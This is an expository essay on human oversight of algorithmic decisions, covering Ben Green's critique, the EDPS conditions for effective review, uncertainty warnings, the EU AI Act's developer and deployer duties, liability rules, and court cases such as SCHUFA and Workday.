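Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others protected the official's discretion or required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require, because they defer to bad outputs and override good ones. He also argues that the policies themselves do harm, because the promise of review makes a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt, and when it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

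The claim that reviewers can't do the job is too strong as a general rule, given how the hotline workers in Allegheny County and the teams in Colorado performed. But the second objection holds even if reviewers sometimes succeed, because an agency can use review to deflect blame without measuring whether it works, much as Optum cited doctors' expertise to defend its hospital software.

Green would move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Amsterdam partly followed this approach when it piloted its welfare model. The main drawback is delay. If caseworkers make worse decisions than the software would, claimants suffer from those mistakes while the agency gathers its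 evidence. Green's rule also does not require the same proof for the existing procedure.

### Conditions for effective oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares much of this scepticism but keeps human oversight as one safeguard among several. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts four necessary conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues:

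1. The system gives the reviewer a means to intervene and override it.
2. She has the information she needs to judge the output.
3. She has agency, meaning that she is really free to use her power to override.
4. She has "fitting intentions", meaning that she wants to protect the people affected.

Poland's employment service met the first condition but not the third. From 2014 to 2019, its software sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

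The fourth condition concerns people's intentions, which employers shape too. EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In Robodebt, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices, not their accuracy.

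Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions may be bad at the task, as the mid-Atlantic bail study suggests. EDPS adds that reviewers need expertise and training that includes examples of the system's failures. It also recommends outside audits that examine how often staff agree with the output. An audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases.

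That figure could mean that officers defer to the system, or that they would have reached the same conclusion anyway, as the judge in Dane County usually did. An office can find out which by having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's output, as EDPS suggests for decisions that are not urgent. This would also protect against the anchoring that affected the pathologists.

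Another of its suggestions comes from airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A benefit office could add invented claims that have been wrongly flagged to its caseworkers' files and count how many the caseworkers clear. Unlike a false score for a real family, an invented claim harms nobody. But staff might learn to recognise the fakes, and they would probably be more alert if they knew managers were testing them.

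The document offers no legal interpretation, so an office doesn't break the law merely by ignoring its advice. It also warns against using review to justify a defective system and says oversight should "complement, not compensate for, systemic weaknesses".

### Warnings on uncertain outputs

A reviewer could work more effectively if she knew which outputs to doubt. Sargeant and colleagues compare two designs that try to tell her. Both measure a model's uncertainty by its entropy, H, which depends on the probability p that the model gives to one of two outcomes:

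H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 1 when the model gives both outcomes a 50 per cent chance, about 0.47 when it gives one of them 90 per cent, and 0 when it is certain. Suppose a benefit office treats an output as uncertain if H is at least 0.9. This would cover claims where the model puts the chance of an overpayment between about 32 and 68 per cent. Under "selective abstention", the software hides its output for these claims and the caseworker decides without it. Under "selective friction", she sees the output with a yellow warning.

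Sargeant and colleagues think friction is easier to defend than abstention under British law. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are rare in a model's training data, so abstention would send more people from those groups into a slower and less consistent process. That could be indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A warning keeps everyone in the same process and still gives the caseworker the model's estimate.

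It is less clear whether the warning would improve decisions. Sargeant and colleagues worry most that a lender will see an uncertain prediction in an applicant's favour and refuse her because of the warning or out of prejudice. They cite Angelova and colleagues for the claim that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups, but that study examined bail judges, so it is only indirect evidence about lending.

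Entropy also measures how close the model's estimate is to 50 per cent, not how likely the estimate is to be wrong. A model trained on a distorted label can produce wrong estimates close to 0 or 100 per cent, and no warning would appear. Friction could help caseworkers make better use of sound but uncertain estimates, but it would do little about the kind of fault that affected the hospital software.

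The Wisconsin Supreme Court required a blunter warning in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the score was not the only basis for the sentence and every report carried five written cautions. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this made judges more sceptical, because judges have limited means to evaluate the tool and the score may still anchor them. Because the cautions are the same on every report, they also can't help a judge decide which scores to distrust.

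### Duties on developers and deployers

Other parts of the AI Act deal with faults before a reviewer sees the output. *Article 10*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for gaps and for biases likely to lead to discrimination. They must also set out their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who used medical cost as a measure of illness would have to write that assumption down, and an auditor could then challenge it. The article also specifically addresses feedback loops.

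This is the part of the Act that most closely matches the view that harm starts in the data, but it can't supply missing outcomes. Even if Rotterdam had documented its selective labels perfectly, it still wouldn't have known how the people it never investigated had behaved.

The Act mostly does not cover systems that run on fixed rules. Article 10 covers only the test data of a system that does not learn from data, and the preamble excludes software that just executes rules written entirely by people. Robodebt and MiDAS would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although they produced false accusations against far more people than most learned models have.

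The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duties, which come closest to covering the manager who allows five minutes per file. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, tell people that they are subject to it, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. A reviewer with no time to read the file arguably lacks the necessary support, but the article sets no minimum time.

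Article 26 also bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a face recognition match from recorded footage. This addresses the problem of police treating a lead as an identification more directly than the two-person check does. Its effect will depend largely on how "solely" is interpreted. Detroit's detectives, for instance, could have argued that the photo line-up was additional evidence against Robert Williams.

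Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for many benefit cases, since disputes can reach back years, as they did in Robodebt. The logs may also omit what the reviewer did with the output.

**When the duties begin.** Articles 10, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for developers to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one standard for high-risk systems as published and the rest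 as still in development.

Systems in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring system for years without these duties, as long as nobody significantly redesigns it.

British public bodies already have a duty to look for bias, but private lenders and employers have no equivalent. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had broken the public sector equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. According to Sargeant and colleagues, the duty begins when a public body buys software, which makes it harder for that body to blame the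 vendor afterwards.

### Compensation for damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

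The directive handles combined faults unusually well. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the damage, the developer's liability to the victim does not fall. For example, if triage software wrongly classes a patient as non-critical and a nurse accepts the result too quickly, the injured patient can claim full compensation from the developer without waiting for the developer and the hospital to agree on their shares of responsibility. The developer may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

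But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss or discrimination alone. Someone who wrongly loses her benefit would usually have no claim under it, unless the experience made her ill. She might be able to seek compensation under the GDPR, but only for damage caused by a breach of that law.

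In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some other claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The loss matters less for decision support than it might seem, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases where software only gave advice and a human then took it into account. The stated reason was that the harm could be traced to the human's act. This assumes a victim can easily prove what went wrong once there is a person to sue. But in the earlier example of an office that served two groups, nobody could tell from the signature on each letter that the model had a higher rate of wrong flags in group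 B.

### Courts that look past the person who signs

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general account and argued that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, since the agency would say that it decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score.

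The ruling makes the legal status of an output depend on how people use it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost all consumer loan applications with poor scores. A score that loan officers often override might not have the same status, even if it was just as inaccurate. The test therefore covers routine deference to scores, but its result doesn't depend on whether a bank overrides them well or badly.

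In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to know, in an understandable form, which of her data the check had used and how. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how changes in her data would have altered the result might be. If a company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

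Such an explanation could expose a wrong income figure or a miscounted debt. It is much less likely to expose a gap between groups, because each person learns only about her own case.

**Workday.** American courts have faced a similar question in employment law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's hiring software. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it wasn't his employer and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to its software. She reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid discrimination law by handing decisions to software.

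In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, potentially a very large group. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. If the agency theory succeeds at trial, a vendor and an employer could both be liable for the same rejection. Shared liability would suit harms caused by both faulty outputs and faulty use better than a rule that forces the court to choose a single decision-maker.

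### American state laws

As passed in 2024, a Colorado law required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, so a deployer could not avoid it just by having a person sign off on the decision. Deployers also had to assess a system's impact and, where feasible, offer an appeal with human review. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026. Even in its original form, the law would not have covered an error that harmed every group equally, such as averaging everyone's wages.

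California's legislature focused on the party making the decision. A 2025 bill, SB 7, would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relied mainly on the software would have needed a human reviewer to gather other relevant information, which is more demanding than approving a score. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, and legislators returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 947.

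### How far each rule reaches

| Rule | Who has the duty | Faulty output | Faulty use | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Deployer, or the maker of a decisive score | Partly: people can contest the result | Only near-automatic deference | Partly, if deciders rely strongly on the score |
| Right to an explanation, after Dun & Bradstreet | Whoever automated the decision | Individual errors, rarely group patterns | No | No |
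| AI Act, Article 14 | Developer | Only if a reviewer notices the fault | Partly: design, but not workload | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Developer | Yes, for learned models | No | Feedback loops only |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Partly: input data and monitoring | Yes, but with no minimum review time | Partly |
| UK public sector equality duty | Public bodies | Bias only | Bias only | Bias only, if the body examines final decisions |
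| Product Liability Directive | Developer | Yes, for injury, property and data | Only if a defect contributed | Yes, for the same kinds of damage |
| Agency theory in the Workday case | Vendor, alongside the employer | Discrimination only | No new duty | Discrimination only |
| Colorado's law as passed in 2024 | Developer and deployer | Discrimination only | Discrimination only | Discrimination only |
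| California's SB 7 (vetoed) | Employer | Only if a reviewer notices the fault | Yes, for over-reliance | Partly |

None of the three AI Act articles expressly requires anyone to measure how many people are wronged by the system and its reviewers together. Article 27 comes closer by requiring public bodies and some private deployers to assess, before they first use a high-risk system, whom it may harm and how they will oversee it. Because this assessment comes before the system is used, it can predict combined faults but can't count how many occur.

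Counting wrongful findings by ethnicity also requires data that privacy law restricts. The amending regulation of 2026 partly removes this obstacle by letting deployers process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which it acknowledges can result from deployers' actions as well as developers'. A benefit office could use this permission to compare final decisions for groups A and B, but the permission does not oblige it to do so.
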